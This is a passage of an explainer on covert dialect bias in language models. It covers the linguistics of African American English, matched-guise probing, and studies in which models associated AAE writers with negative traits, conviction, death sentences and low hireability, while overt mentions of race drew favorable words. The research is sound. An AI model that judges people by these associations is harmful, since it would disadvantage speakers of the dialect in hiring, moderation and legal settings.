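# Racial, dialect and class bias in language models with fixed parameters, and whether such models can adapt to social context

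## Dialects, social norms and what is fixed in a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers call a model biased when it systematically describes, judges or serves people of one social group worse than people of another. This can happen even when nobody names the group, because grammar and word choice often reveal where a writer grew up, and sometimes the writer's race and class. A model that learns from human writing also learns what people associate with each way of talking. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, lists among the harms of current models discrimination against people merely because they use a dialect such as African American English.

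Most language models do not keep learning from the people who use them, because developers stop changing the models' parameters before release. Those people speak many dialects, and their ideas of acceptable behavior keep changing. Whether a model with fixed parameters can adapt to a person and a situation depends on what a dialect conveys and on exactly what is fixed.

### Dialects and the standard

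A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, and everyone speaks at least one, as the linguist John Rickford explained in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (1997). Dialects form when distance or social barriers separate groups of speakers, whose speech then changes independently. The distinction between a dialect and a language depends more on politics than on grammar. Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages even though their speakers generally understand each other, while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot.

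Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that US schools, employers and edited publications treat as the norm. Linguistically, it is one dialect among many, and its standing comes from social norms, which *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy et al., 2024) defines as a group's shared standards of acceptable behavior. Both these norms and speech vary with the setting, so *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl et al., 2024) separates dialect, which depends on who is speaking, from register, which depends on the occasion, and from period, which depends on the time period. One person may use many features of a dialect in the street and few in a sermon or a letter.

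African American English (AAE) is a variety that many Black Americans speak. Older texts often call it Ebonics, a name that became notorious in December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California recognized the variety as the primary language of the district's African American students. Much of the public reaction was scornful, and people called the variety "lazy English" or worse. Linguists disagreed, and the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

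"Rule-governed" means that speakers follow regular patterns, mostly unconsciously, that allow some forms and exclude others. Rickford's example is the dropping of final consonants. AAE speakers may say "tes" for "test" and "han" for "hand", but they do not say "pan" for "pant". They can drop the last consonant only if it matches the one before it in voicing, that is, if the vocal cords vibrate for both or for neither. The vocal cords vibrate for both consonants in "nd" and for neither in "st", but only for the "n" in "nt". If speakers dropped consonants out of laziness, they would also say "pan" for "pant".

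The grammar is just as regular. These three features turn up often in written AAE:

| Feature | AAE | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be runnin. | He is usually running. |
| Absence of "is" and "are" | She a teacher. | She is a teacher. |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |

Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. "He runnin" means that he is running now, while "He be runnin" means that he runs habitually. SAE needs an adverb such as "usually" to make the same distinction. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, includes a test of the rule. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because the arrangement recurs from church to church, but "The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, because a single pool stays in one place.

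Speakers of African American English can omit "is" and "are" or keep them, as in "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher", and "You cooking beans tonight?" is an ordinary question. But the verb stays in "I'm happy" and "It's a dog", according to Green's entry on *African American English / Predicative noun phrases* in the same atlas. Negative concord uses several negative forms in a sentence to express a single negation, so a reader who cancels them against each other will misread the sentence.

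Outsiders misunderstand AAE. Rickford gave 25 Black and 25 white Americans the sentence "She BIN married", with stress on "BIN", and asked whether the woman was still married. The stressed "BIN" means that she is, and has been for a long time. This was understood by 23 of the Black respondents but only 8 of the white respondents. The test was small and informal, but the gap is large, and the misunderstanding is about a plain matter of fact.

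A dialect gives only probabilistic evidence about its speaker. Habitual "be" and the missing "is" are rare or absent in the everyday speech of white Americans, so they point fairly strongly to a Black speaker. Some other features of AAE are weaker evidence because Southern white dialects share them. AAE's distinctive verb forms are more common among working-class than middle-class speakers, and among adolescents than the middle-aged. Dialect features can also suggest a region. For example, AAE in southwest Louisiana may share patterns with Louisiana Creole. Yet many African Americans do not speak AAE, and probably nobody uses all of its features all of the time, so a listener who infers race or class from a sentence is guessing. The guess can still harm the speaker, since people who speak AAE face bias in education, housing, employment and criminal justice, according to *Disparities in LLM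 Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025).

### How a language model works

A language model computes one thing:

p(next token | context; θ)

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from its context and its parameters. The context is all the text the model receives as input. The parameters, written θ (theta), are the numbers inside the model that turn the context into probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

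In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the context "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. The program uses this same process to answer a question, write a reference or describe a stranger's character.

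Training sets the values of θ. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts θ slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The goal is to find the θ that maximizes the sum of log p(token | preceding tokens; θ) over the training text. Nothing in that sum distinguishes facts from prejudices. A model learns that the square root of 4 is 2, and it also learns to predict "he" after "The professor said that" if "he" usually follows those words in the training text.

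After pre-training alone, a model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin show an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. To correct this, developers post-train the model in stages. They first train it on many examples of instructions with good responses. They then use pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one to the other, and train the model to make the preferred kind more probable. Often they use these preferences to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A last stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. These stages all change θ, so the parameters of a finished chatbot reflect the tastes of the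 people who wrote and ranked the answers as well as the text of the web.

After training, only the context changes. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the user adds. Its maximum length, called the context window, is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more in current models. The context is the model's only source of information about who is speaking. If a user writes "He be runnin", that phrase can shift the probability of every token that follows.

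### What "static" can mean

Researchers can call a language model static in the sense that its parameters, θ, do not change after training. Between releases, a teenager in Oakland and a lawyer in Boston use the same parameters, and nothing either of them types alters those parameters.

A language model with fixed parameters θ still gives different probabilities for different contexts, just as a fixed formula gives different results for different values of x. If a model misreads "She BIN married", a user can explain the stressed "BIN" in the prompt, and the rest of the conversation may go better. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and stress that, unlike training, it changes no parameters and its effect ends with the conversation. For the effect to carry over, someone has to include the explanation in the next context too.

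The product also changes over the years, because developers periodically replace the model. Each release has new parameters, which can bring in new words, facts and manners. Grieve and colleagues think developers need to update models with contemporary text, because language keeps changing, often unpredictably, and models will otherwise become obsolete. They also expect it to become harder to collect fresh samples of purely human language as people write more text with the help of language models.

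Developers replace parameters only at intervals, though, while usage changes continuously. A term that becomes offensive the month after training ends keeps its old associations in θ₁ for as long as θ₁ is in service, however often individual users explain the change. θ₂ may inherit those associations if the developer trains it on much of the same text. Varying input and periodic replacement both complicate the claim that fixed parameters freeze social norms, but neither automatically corrects outdated associations.

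### Whose language a model reproduces

If θ preserves something from the training text, it matters whose text it was. Grieve and colleagues argue that no sample is a sample of language in general, although developers tend to describe their data loosely as a broad sample of the internet. They define a variety of language as a population of texts distinguished by external circumstances: the social background of the people who produced them, the setting and the period. A corpus, the text on which a developer trains a model, is a sample from such a population. Every language model therefore models the variety that its corpus represents, "even if that variety of language is unknown". This is true even if the sample is poor, as a few conversations and emails from Great Britain would be for British English.

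Problems arise when the variety in the corpus differs from the one the developer meant to cover. Suppose a company wants to model American English but collects mostly texts by highly educated, middle-class white people from the big coastal cities. The resulting model will predict those people's writing well, but it will do less well on sentences by speakers of AAE in the South, whose language is also American English. The same problem affects vocabulary on a smaller scale. A model trained only on American text will tend to misinterpret a British driver who writes about putting a suitcase in the "boot".

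This seems right as far as understanding goes, and it means that a model is not neutral between dialects just because nobody intended a preference. The proposed remedy for stereotypes is less well supported. Grieve and colleagues reason that models portray some groups badly partly because those groups do not get to portray themselves in the training data, so adding more of their own writing should help. Their position paper reports no experiment on this. In 2024 they wrote that their approach "provides a principled solution" to stereotyping, but in the journal version, *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025), they changed this to "potentially provides". The caution is sensible because adding text by AAE speakers does not remove what other people have written about them.

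Grieve and colleagues concede that a model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus of English would still produce some racist output, because some English writing is racist. They suggest giving certain varieties extra weight in training, so somebody must decide which ones. The theory also best fits a model that has only been pre-trained. Post-training pushes a chatbot toward answers that raters prefer, which makes its language less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation, as Grieve and colleagues note of ChatGPT.

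### Three kinds of harm

"Bias" covers several harms that researchers have to measure differently. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that the vague label "algorithmic bias" can hide how serious the consequences are and who bears them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts the harms of automated systems into five types, three of which matter most for dialect.

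Representational harm is a demeaning or distorted portrayal of a group, and it can injure people who have never used the model. A model causes this harm if it is asked for dialogue in AAE and produces an offensive caricature. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) classifies models' stereotypical uses of the dialect as representational harm.

Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of goods such as jobs, housing or welfare benefits. For example, a model that ranks job applicants might place one of two equally qualified people lower because her written answers contain habitual "be". To detect this, a tester has to hold the qualifications constant and vary only the dialect.

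Quality-of-service harm means that a system works less well for some people than for others. Speech recognition is the familiar case. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which transcription programs performed worse on AAE and on regional dialects. Testers can measure this harm by comparing accuracy across groups of speakers.

The boundaries between these harms are not sharp. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* treats poor understanding of AAE as an unfair allocation because a language model is itself a resource and AAE speakers get less out of it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) focuses on timing instead. Bad service often does harm as soon as the output appears, while a lost job comes later, when an employer acts on the output. One error can cause both kinds of harm, for example when a company transcribes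 its job interviews automatically and a language model scores the transcripts. Mistakes in transcribing AAE will lower some candidates' scores, but an auditor who tests the scoring model on clean transcripts will find nothing wrong with it.

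## How matched-guise probing exposes dialect prejudice

People often conceal their prejudices or are unaware of them, so psychologists measure indirectly what listeners associate with a way of speaking. The matched-guise method, developed in Montreal in the late 1950s, does this with little more than recorded voices. In 2024 researchers adapted it to language models, some of which describe Black people very positively when the prompt explicitly mentions them.

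### Voices and landlords

In a 1960 study, Wallace Lambert and colleagues examined how Montrealers regarded speakers of English and French. They recorded four bilingual men reading the same passage in both languages and added one recording from each of two other men. They told listeners that the ten recordings were of ten different men and asked them to rate each speaker's personality. Because the speaker and passage were the same, any difference between a bilingual man's two ratings presumably came from what listeners associated with the languages. Psychologists call his two recordings matched guises.

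Kircher (2014) reports in *Thirty Years After Bill 101* that the 130 listeners were young Montrealers from both language groups, and that both groups regarded English more favorably. English speakers held most of the economic power in the city, and Kircher suggests that the French speakers had absorbed the wider society's low opinion of them. But a university handout by Schiffman notes that the French speakers rated the French guises higher for kindness and religiosity.

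Soukup points out in *On matching speaker (dis)guises* that Lambert's team offered no direct evidence that listeners failed to recognize the repeated voices, though recognition may not matter. When Soukup tried out a similar test in Oman, a young man recognized his aunt in both guises and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language, than when she spoke Arabic. A more serious objection is that the method treats one way of speaking as the mark of one social group, although most people switch between several ways of speaking. This objection also applies to language models, since a tweet in AAE shows how somebody wrote on one occasion, and the same person may write a job application quite differently.

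The prejudices that listeners show in laboratory ratings can also keep people from getting a home. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, tested this on landlords around San Francisco. John Baugh, a Black linguist who speaks AAE, Chicano English and SAE, telephoned each landlord three times, at least half an hour apart, using a different dialect, name and return number each time. He always opened with the same sentence about the advertised apartment. In Woodside, where about 95% of residents were white, he got an appointment 70.1% of the time in SAE, 28.7% in AAE and 21.8% in Chicano English. In East Palo Alto, where Black residents were the largest group, he got one 79.3% of the time in AAE and 57.6% in SAE.

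To check whether Baugh was performing caricatures, the team played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who had to pick each speaker's ethnicity and sex from six combinations. The students identified even his least convincing guise as intended more than 80% of the time. But Baugh made every call himself and knew what the team expected to find. In *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, Massey and Lundy used male and female callers in Philadelphia in spring 1999 to compare white middle-class English, Black-accented English and AAE. They made 474 calls about 79 rental units, and landlords often did not call back, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *prof looks at housing access* (2001). Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals* reported that Black callers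 had less access to housing than white callers, and women had less than men.

A landlord on the telephone hears a caller's pitch and vowels as well as grammar, while a model that reads text receives only grammar, vocabulary and spelling.

### From listeners to probabilities

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapt the matched-guise technique by putting a language model in the listener's place. Their method, matched-guise probing, gives the model the same content in two dialects and compares what it predicts about the speaker. The input never mentions race, so if the predictions differ, the bias is covert, meaning that features such as dialect trigger it when no group is named.

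They started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "I be" with "I am". They inserted each text into a prompt that stops just before describing the speaker, such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be'. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next token.

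The wording of a prompt can shift these probabilities unpredictably, so the team used nine templates. Some referred to "the person" and others to "people", "he" or "she". The adjectives came from a list of 84 that psychologists had used in surveys of racial stereotypes. The team kept the 37 that were single tokens in every model's vocabulary, because a model gives a single token's probability directly.

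To summarize the results, the team calculated an association score for each adjective x, prompt template v and model θ:

q(x; v, θ) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | v(aᵢ); θ) / p(x | v(sᵢ); θ) ]

Here aᵢ is the AAE text of pair i, sᵢ is its SAE translation, and v(aᵢ) is the template with the AAE text inserted. The formula divides the adjective's probability after the AAE text by its probability after the SAE text for each of the n pairs, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE, a negative score means more with SAE, and zero means no difference on average.

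The following example uses three pairs and invented probabilities for the adjective "lazy":

| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.405 |

The association score is (0.693 + 0 + 0.405) / 3, or about 0.366. Since e to the power of 0.366 is about 1.44, "lazy" is typically 44% more probable after the AAE text. But its probability never exceeds 0.6%, so this imaginary model would hardly ever write the word after either text. The score measures only the relative shift, so it allows a fair comparison between rare and common adjectives, but a high score may concern a word that users almost never see.

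Translated pairs keep the content constant, but real people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The team therefore repeated the tests on 2,000 unpaired tweets, some strongly associated with African Americans and others with white people. This is closer to what happens if an employer's software reads two applicants' posts, although a difference in the scores may then come from the topics. For unpaired texts, the formula compares the adjective's average probability after all the AAE texts with its average after all the SAE texts:

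q(x; v, θ) = log [ Σ p(x | v(aᵢ); θ) / Σ p(x | v(sᵢ); θ) ]

With the invented numbers, this gives log(0.013 / 0.009), or 0.368, almost the same as before. The results of the two formulas can differ more on real data, because texts that make the adjective especially probable dominate the sums.

### The match with old stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Facebook's RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, and one version each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of them, and other researchers have tested newer models. The results still matter because this was the first study to measure dialect prejudice in language models.

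To compare the models with people, the team used four American surveys. Katz and Braly (1933), Gilbert (1951) and Karlins and colleagues (1969) conducted the first three, known as the Princeton Trilogy, and Bergsieker and colleagues (2012) conducted the fourth. Each time, participants chose from the list the five adjectives that best characterized an ethnic group, such as African Americans. Their choices became more favorable over the decades, although psychologists dispute whether the stereotypes themselves faded.

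The team also measured overt bias by replacing the tweets with descriptions such as "Black" and "white". The table shows the strongest associations reported in their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The human rows omit adjectives outside the 37, so they are not the surveys' original top fives.

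| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid |
| People, 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, covert (order varies) | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, covert | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
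| GPT-4, covert | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-3.5, overt | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4, overt | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

The last two models responded very differently to explicit mentions of race and to dialect. GPT-4, for example, favored "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt included the word "Black", but "suspicious" and "ignorant" when it included a tweet in AAE and didn't mention race.

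The team compared the models with each survey by ranking all the adjectives by association score and measuring how close the survey's five adjectives came to the top, with extra credit for matching their order. Identical top fives would score 1, and random rankings averaged 0.162. Agreement with the 1933 survey ranged from 0.324 for GPT-2 to 0.466 for GPT-3.5. Agreement fell with each later survey, and by 2012 it was between 0.186 and 0.230, not significantly above chance for any model. The comparison omits GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface revealed only the five most probable tokens. The models' training data came largely from the modern web, so the resemblance to 1933 does not mean that they learned from texts of the 1930s.

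The overt associations showed the opposite trend and agreed most with the 2012 survey, but this result is much weaker. Only RoBERTa agreed with that survey significantly more than chance, at 0.409. GPT-2 and T5 were slightly closer to the 1969 survey, and neither was significantly above chance for any year. There is stronger evidence that most models' overt associations were far more favorable than their covert ones. GPT-2's overt associations were the least favorable of the five models, with "dirty" and "suspicious" among its top adjectives.

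Hofmann and colleagues also concluded that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in experiments. They averaged people's ratings of how favorable the top five adjectives in each list were, on a scale from −2 to 2. The models' averages were lower than the 1933 survey's, largely because people had included "musical" and "religious", while the models' covert lists contained almost nothing positive.

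This comparison is not entirely fair, because the surveys asked people openly about African Americans, while the probe tested the models covertly. A person who chooses "loyal" on a questionnaire may still react badly to someone speaking AAE. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker who gave an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in SAE. The measures differed too, since the surveys counted the adjectives people chose most often, while the probe ranked adjectives by how much more probable they were with AAE than with SAE, even if they remained improbable. The data support the claim that the models' covert associations were very negative, but not that the models were more prejudiced than people.

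### Hypothetical jobs and verdicts

The team also ran the procedure with 84 occupations in place of the adjectives, having each model complete sentences such as "A person who says '...' is a". The average association score was −0.046, so a typical job title was about 4% less probable after AAE. The occupations least associated with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, musician and comedian.

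The team then compared the scores with Americans' ratings of how prestigious each job is, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each 0.1 increase in a job's score was associated with a prestige rating about 0.8 points lower, and the scores explained 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5, the scores explained only 2% of the variation, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the model's strong association of AAE with music and entertainment. GPT-4 could not provide the probabilities needed for this analysis. The evidence linking dialect to low-prestige work therefore comes from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which was trained with human feedback.

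For the criminal cases, the team described a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, quoted one of the tweets as the defendant's statement, and compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In another test the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between "life" and "death". A third test asked whether the speaker's IQ was "high" or "low". These are the percentages of unfavorable outcomes, with the breakdown by model and the IQ results from the preprint:

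| Model | Convicted, AAE / SAE | Death sentence, AAE / SAE | Low IQ, AAE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 29.2 | 58.7 / 53.7 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 / 60.9 | 33.4 / 30.0 | 72.1 / 60.4 |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1 / 13.0 | 72.8 / 67.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 / 34.5 | 41.0 / 30.2 | 36.7 / 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 / 35.3 | 10.5 / 6.2 | 94.5 / 83.0 |
| All models | 68.7 / 62.1 | 27.7 / 22.8 | 67.0 / 60.3 |

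The gaps in the bottom row are modest, but some models had larger ones. The gap in convictions was 18 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4. The overall gap is smaller because GPT-2 and RoBERTa account for three quarters of the conviction runs. The largest GPT-2, however, convicted speakers of both dialects equally often, and the smaller RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 chose death more often for SAE speakers.

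The researchers report extremely small p-values for the pooled results, but these deserve less weight than the consistency across models. The p-values come from a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, and the same tweets recur with every prompt and version.

### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues examined whether dialect prejudice disappears as models grow larger or are trained on human feedback.

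The study measures the prejudice with a single number, stereotype strength, which is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. It compares stereotype strength with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.

Larger models generally predicted AAE better. Perplexity on AAE tweets fell from 460 in the smallest GPT-2 to 296 in the largest, though it was still about three times as high as on SAE. Yet covert stereotypes did not weaken with size, so familiarity with a dialect evidently does not remove the associations that come with it. Stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. Overt stereotypes tended to weaken as models grew.

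The evidence that prejudice grows with model size is thin. GPT-2 showed almost no trend, with prejudice strengths of 0.087, 0.090, 0.105 and 0.089 from its smallest version to its largest. The class of very large models contained only GPT-3.5, which scored 0.187 but differs from the other models in much more than size.

To test the effect of human feedback, the team compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. GPT-3's top five overt associations were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive. The average favorability of the overt adjectives rose from about −0.22 to 1.047. (The published version omits the minus sign, but the preprint has it, and it fits both GPT-3's adjectives and the reported test statistic better.) The favorability of the covert adjectives changed little, from −1.146 to −1.029, and covert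 stereotype strength went from 0.153 to 0.187. Neither change was statistically significant.

Training with feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias. The published paper also states that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but its test does not establish that. The test does not rule out a covert effect either, because it compares only one pair of commercial models on nine prompts. Controlled experiments that apply different post-training to the same starting model can answer the question better.

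A developer who tested only for overt bias would have seen a large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the problem was solved. Sharese King, who co-wrote the study, told UChicago News in *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that "we don't have a solution yet".

### Is it really the dialect?

A positive association score shows that a model reacts to some difference between the texts, but the tweets differ in more than AAE grammar. In one example pair from the preprint by Hofmann and colleagues, the translation replaces a form of the n-word with "guy". Another translation changes "finna" ("about to") to "finally". The translators also added punctuation and replaced slang, so some SAE versions are more formal as well as more standard.

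The researchers isolated the grammar with minimal pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". They tested eight features of AAE this way in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and on average every feature evoked the 1933 stereotype. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect, with a stereotype strength of 0.111. A missing "is" or "are" scored 0.058, and a missing verb ending, as in "she sing", only 0.013. In a related test, sentences with at least three AAE features had more than twice the stereotype strength of sentences with one. Since the researchers changed only these features, the features must have caused the shift.

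The models might still be biased against any text that departs from the standard. To test this, the team corrupted SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words. The noisy tweets were much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but their stereotype strength was only half as high, 0.048 against 0.097. If deviation alone were the cause, the noisy text should have scored higher than AAE. The researchers explain this still considerable effect by noting that random damage sometimes imitates AAE, for example by deleting an "is". They also tried an error that does not occur in AAE, "he am going", and it had no such effect. A general bias against errors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may contribute to it.

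To check whether the models disfavor all dialects, the team tested them with short stories in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. Average stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the last was not significantly different from zero. Results varied by model, however. RoBERTa's score for Indian English was almost as high as its score for AAE, and T5 had no significant score for any of the three. The test measured only the 1933 stereotype of African Americans, so it would miss different prejudices that a model might have about Indian speakers.

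Comparing AAE with Appalachian English also helps separate race from class. "Dirty", "stupid" and "lazy" are also insults for poor people, and AAE can suggest a speaker's class as well as race. Appalachians, most of whom are white, face similar stereotypes about their intelligence. AAE's higher score than Appalachian English suggests that the models' associations go beyond class, but the difference is small and only just significant.

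The covert results depended little on the wording of the prompt. Under all nine templates, the covert associations agreed most with the older surveys, and the adjective scores from different templates correlated strongly in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The correlations were lower in GPT-3.5, though still above 0.5. GPT-3.5 was much more sensitive to the choice of tweets. Its adjective scores for paired and unpaired texts correlated at only 0.19, compared with 0.70 or more in the older models, mainly because words such as "musical" scored high only with the paired texts. The overt results varied more with wording, and a few templates gave notably different associations. An auditor who uses one prompt and one set of texts could therefore get an unrepresentative result.

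### From probabilities to decisions

The murder trials are the most alarming part of the study and the furthest from any real use. The model's only evidence was the "statement," an ordinary tweet with no connection to a crime. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out other evidence because it would have made the effect of dialect harder to isolate. They oppose any use of language models for such decisions.

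A death-sentence rate of 27.7% is the share of trials in which the tweet raised the probability of "death" relative to "life", not the share in which the model would have written "death". The team divided each outcome's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet, and counted the outcome with the higher result as the decision. If, to use invented numbers, a tweet raised the probability of "death" from 1% to 1.2% while "life" stayed at 50%, the procedure would count this as a death sentence, although "life" would still be over 40 times as probable. The difference between dialects is still informative, because the procedure treats AAE and SAE alike.

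The researchers measured word probabilities rather than having the models write out verdicts, because RoBERTa cannot generate text in the ordinary way and some of the others would have refused unless the researchers had circumvented their safeguards. This made the models comparable, but it also bypassed refusals that an ordinary user would meet. It also makes some press coverage misleading. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* opened with the sentence "ChatGPT is a closet racist", but the probe found that a change of dialect shifts the probabilities of certain words, not that the model holds a secret opinion.

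How much such shifts matter in practice depends on the system around the model. Some employers already use software to analyze applicants' social media posts. If a hiring program gives a model a detailed résumé and strict criteria, strong evidence about the applicant's skills may outweigh a slight effect of dialect. But if it ranks hundreds of similar applicants by a score from the model, many will be nearly tied, and even a small penalty for "he be working" can determine who gets an interview.

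## Later tests on newer models, other dialects and speech

The 2024 study measured the probabilities of single words, many of which the models would rarely have written. Researchers have since asked newer models for explicit ratings, as an employer or a content moderator might. The prejudice against AAE appears in these written answers too, and some of the gaps are very large.

### Yes-or-no judgments from 19 models

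Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as toxic or polite. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested whether dialect affects the labels. The tests ran between January and March 2026 on 19 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Törnberg constructed 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each in an SAE and an AAE version with the same content, and asked each model yes-or-no questions about them, repeating each question 50 times. The gap between dialects is the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for SAE.

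| Question about the text or writer | Average gap, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first two gaps were statistically significant in every model, and the gap in hireability was significant in 14. The two largest gaps are the easiest to excuse, because many Americans do consider AAE unprofessional and a model's "no" may accurately reflect that convention, however unfair it is. The same excuse does not apply to intelligence or hireability, because the two versions had the same content.

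Some of the effect may come from informality, because the AAE versions also contained "ain't", "gon'" and endings such as "workin'", which are casual in many kinds of English. The study used only 35 pairs of texts, and asking the same question 50 times added little information because most of the models were set to answer as predictably as possible. Törnberg therefore averaged the repeated answers and tested the differences across texts. The Gemini models did not answer about a fifth to a quarter of the requests, mostly because they refused questions about negative traits, and the analysis excludes those cases.

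When Törnberg varied the person's first name instead of the dialect, all 19 models slightly favored Black applicants on hireability. Hofmann and colleagues found the same split between overt and covert bias in GPT-4. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see, but the experiment did not examine the models' training.

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these 19. The gap on professional tone ranged from 14.5 points in one model to 98.8 in another, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular later model. But they show that the problem persisted through several generations of models and was common to models from the United States, Europe and China.

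### Judging two tweets side by side

An employer who uses a model to choose among applicants may ask it to compare them directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the bias worse. The researchers used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and three models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3, and a small OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six opposing pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. In one condition they rated a single tweet, and in the other they rated both tweets in a pair in one answer. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most frequent score.

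To measure the size of a gap they used Cohen's d:

d = mean of (SAE score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

If three pairs differ by 2, 1 and 0 points, for example, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, so d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the three models rated tweets alone, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. Almost every difference favored SAE, but many were small.

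Side by side, the gaps generally widened. DeepSeek-V3's d rose by about 52% on average, and the number of traits on which it exceeded 0.5 went from 8 to 11 of the 12. These are some of the average scores from the side-by-side condition:

| Trait | Llama 3.1, SAE / AAE | GPT-4.0-mini, SAE / AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |
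| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
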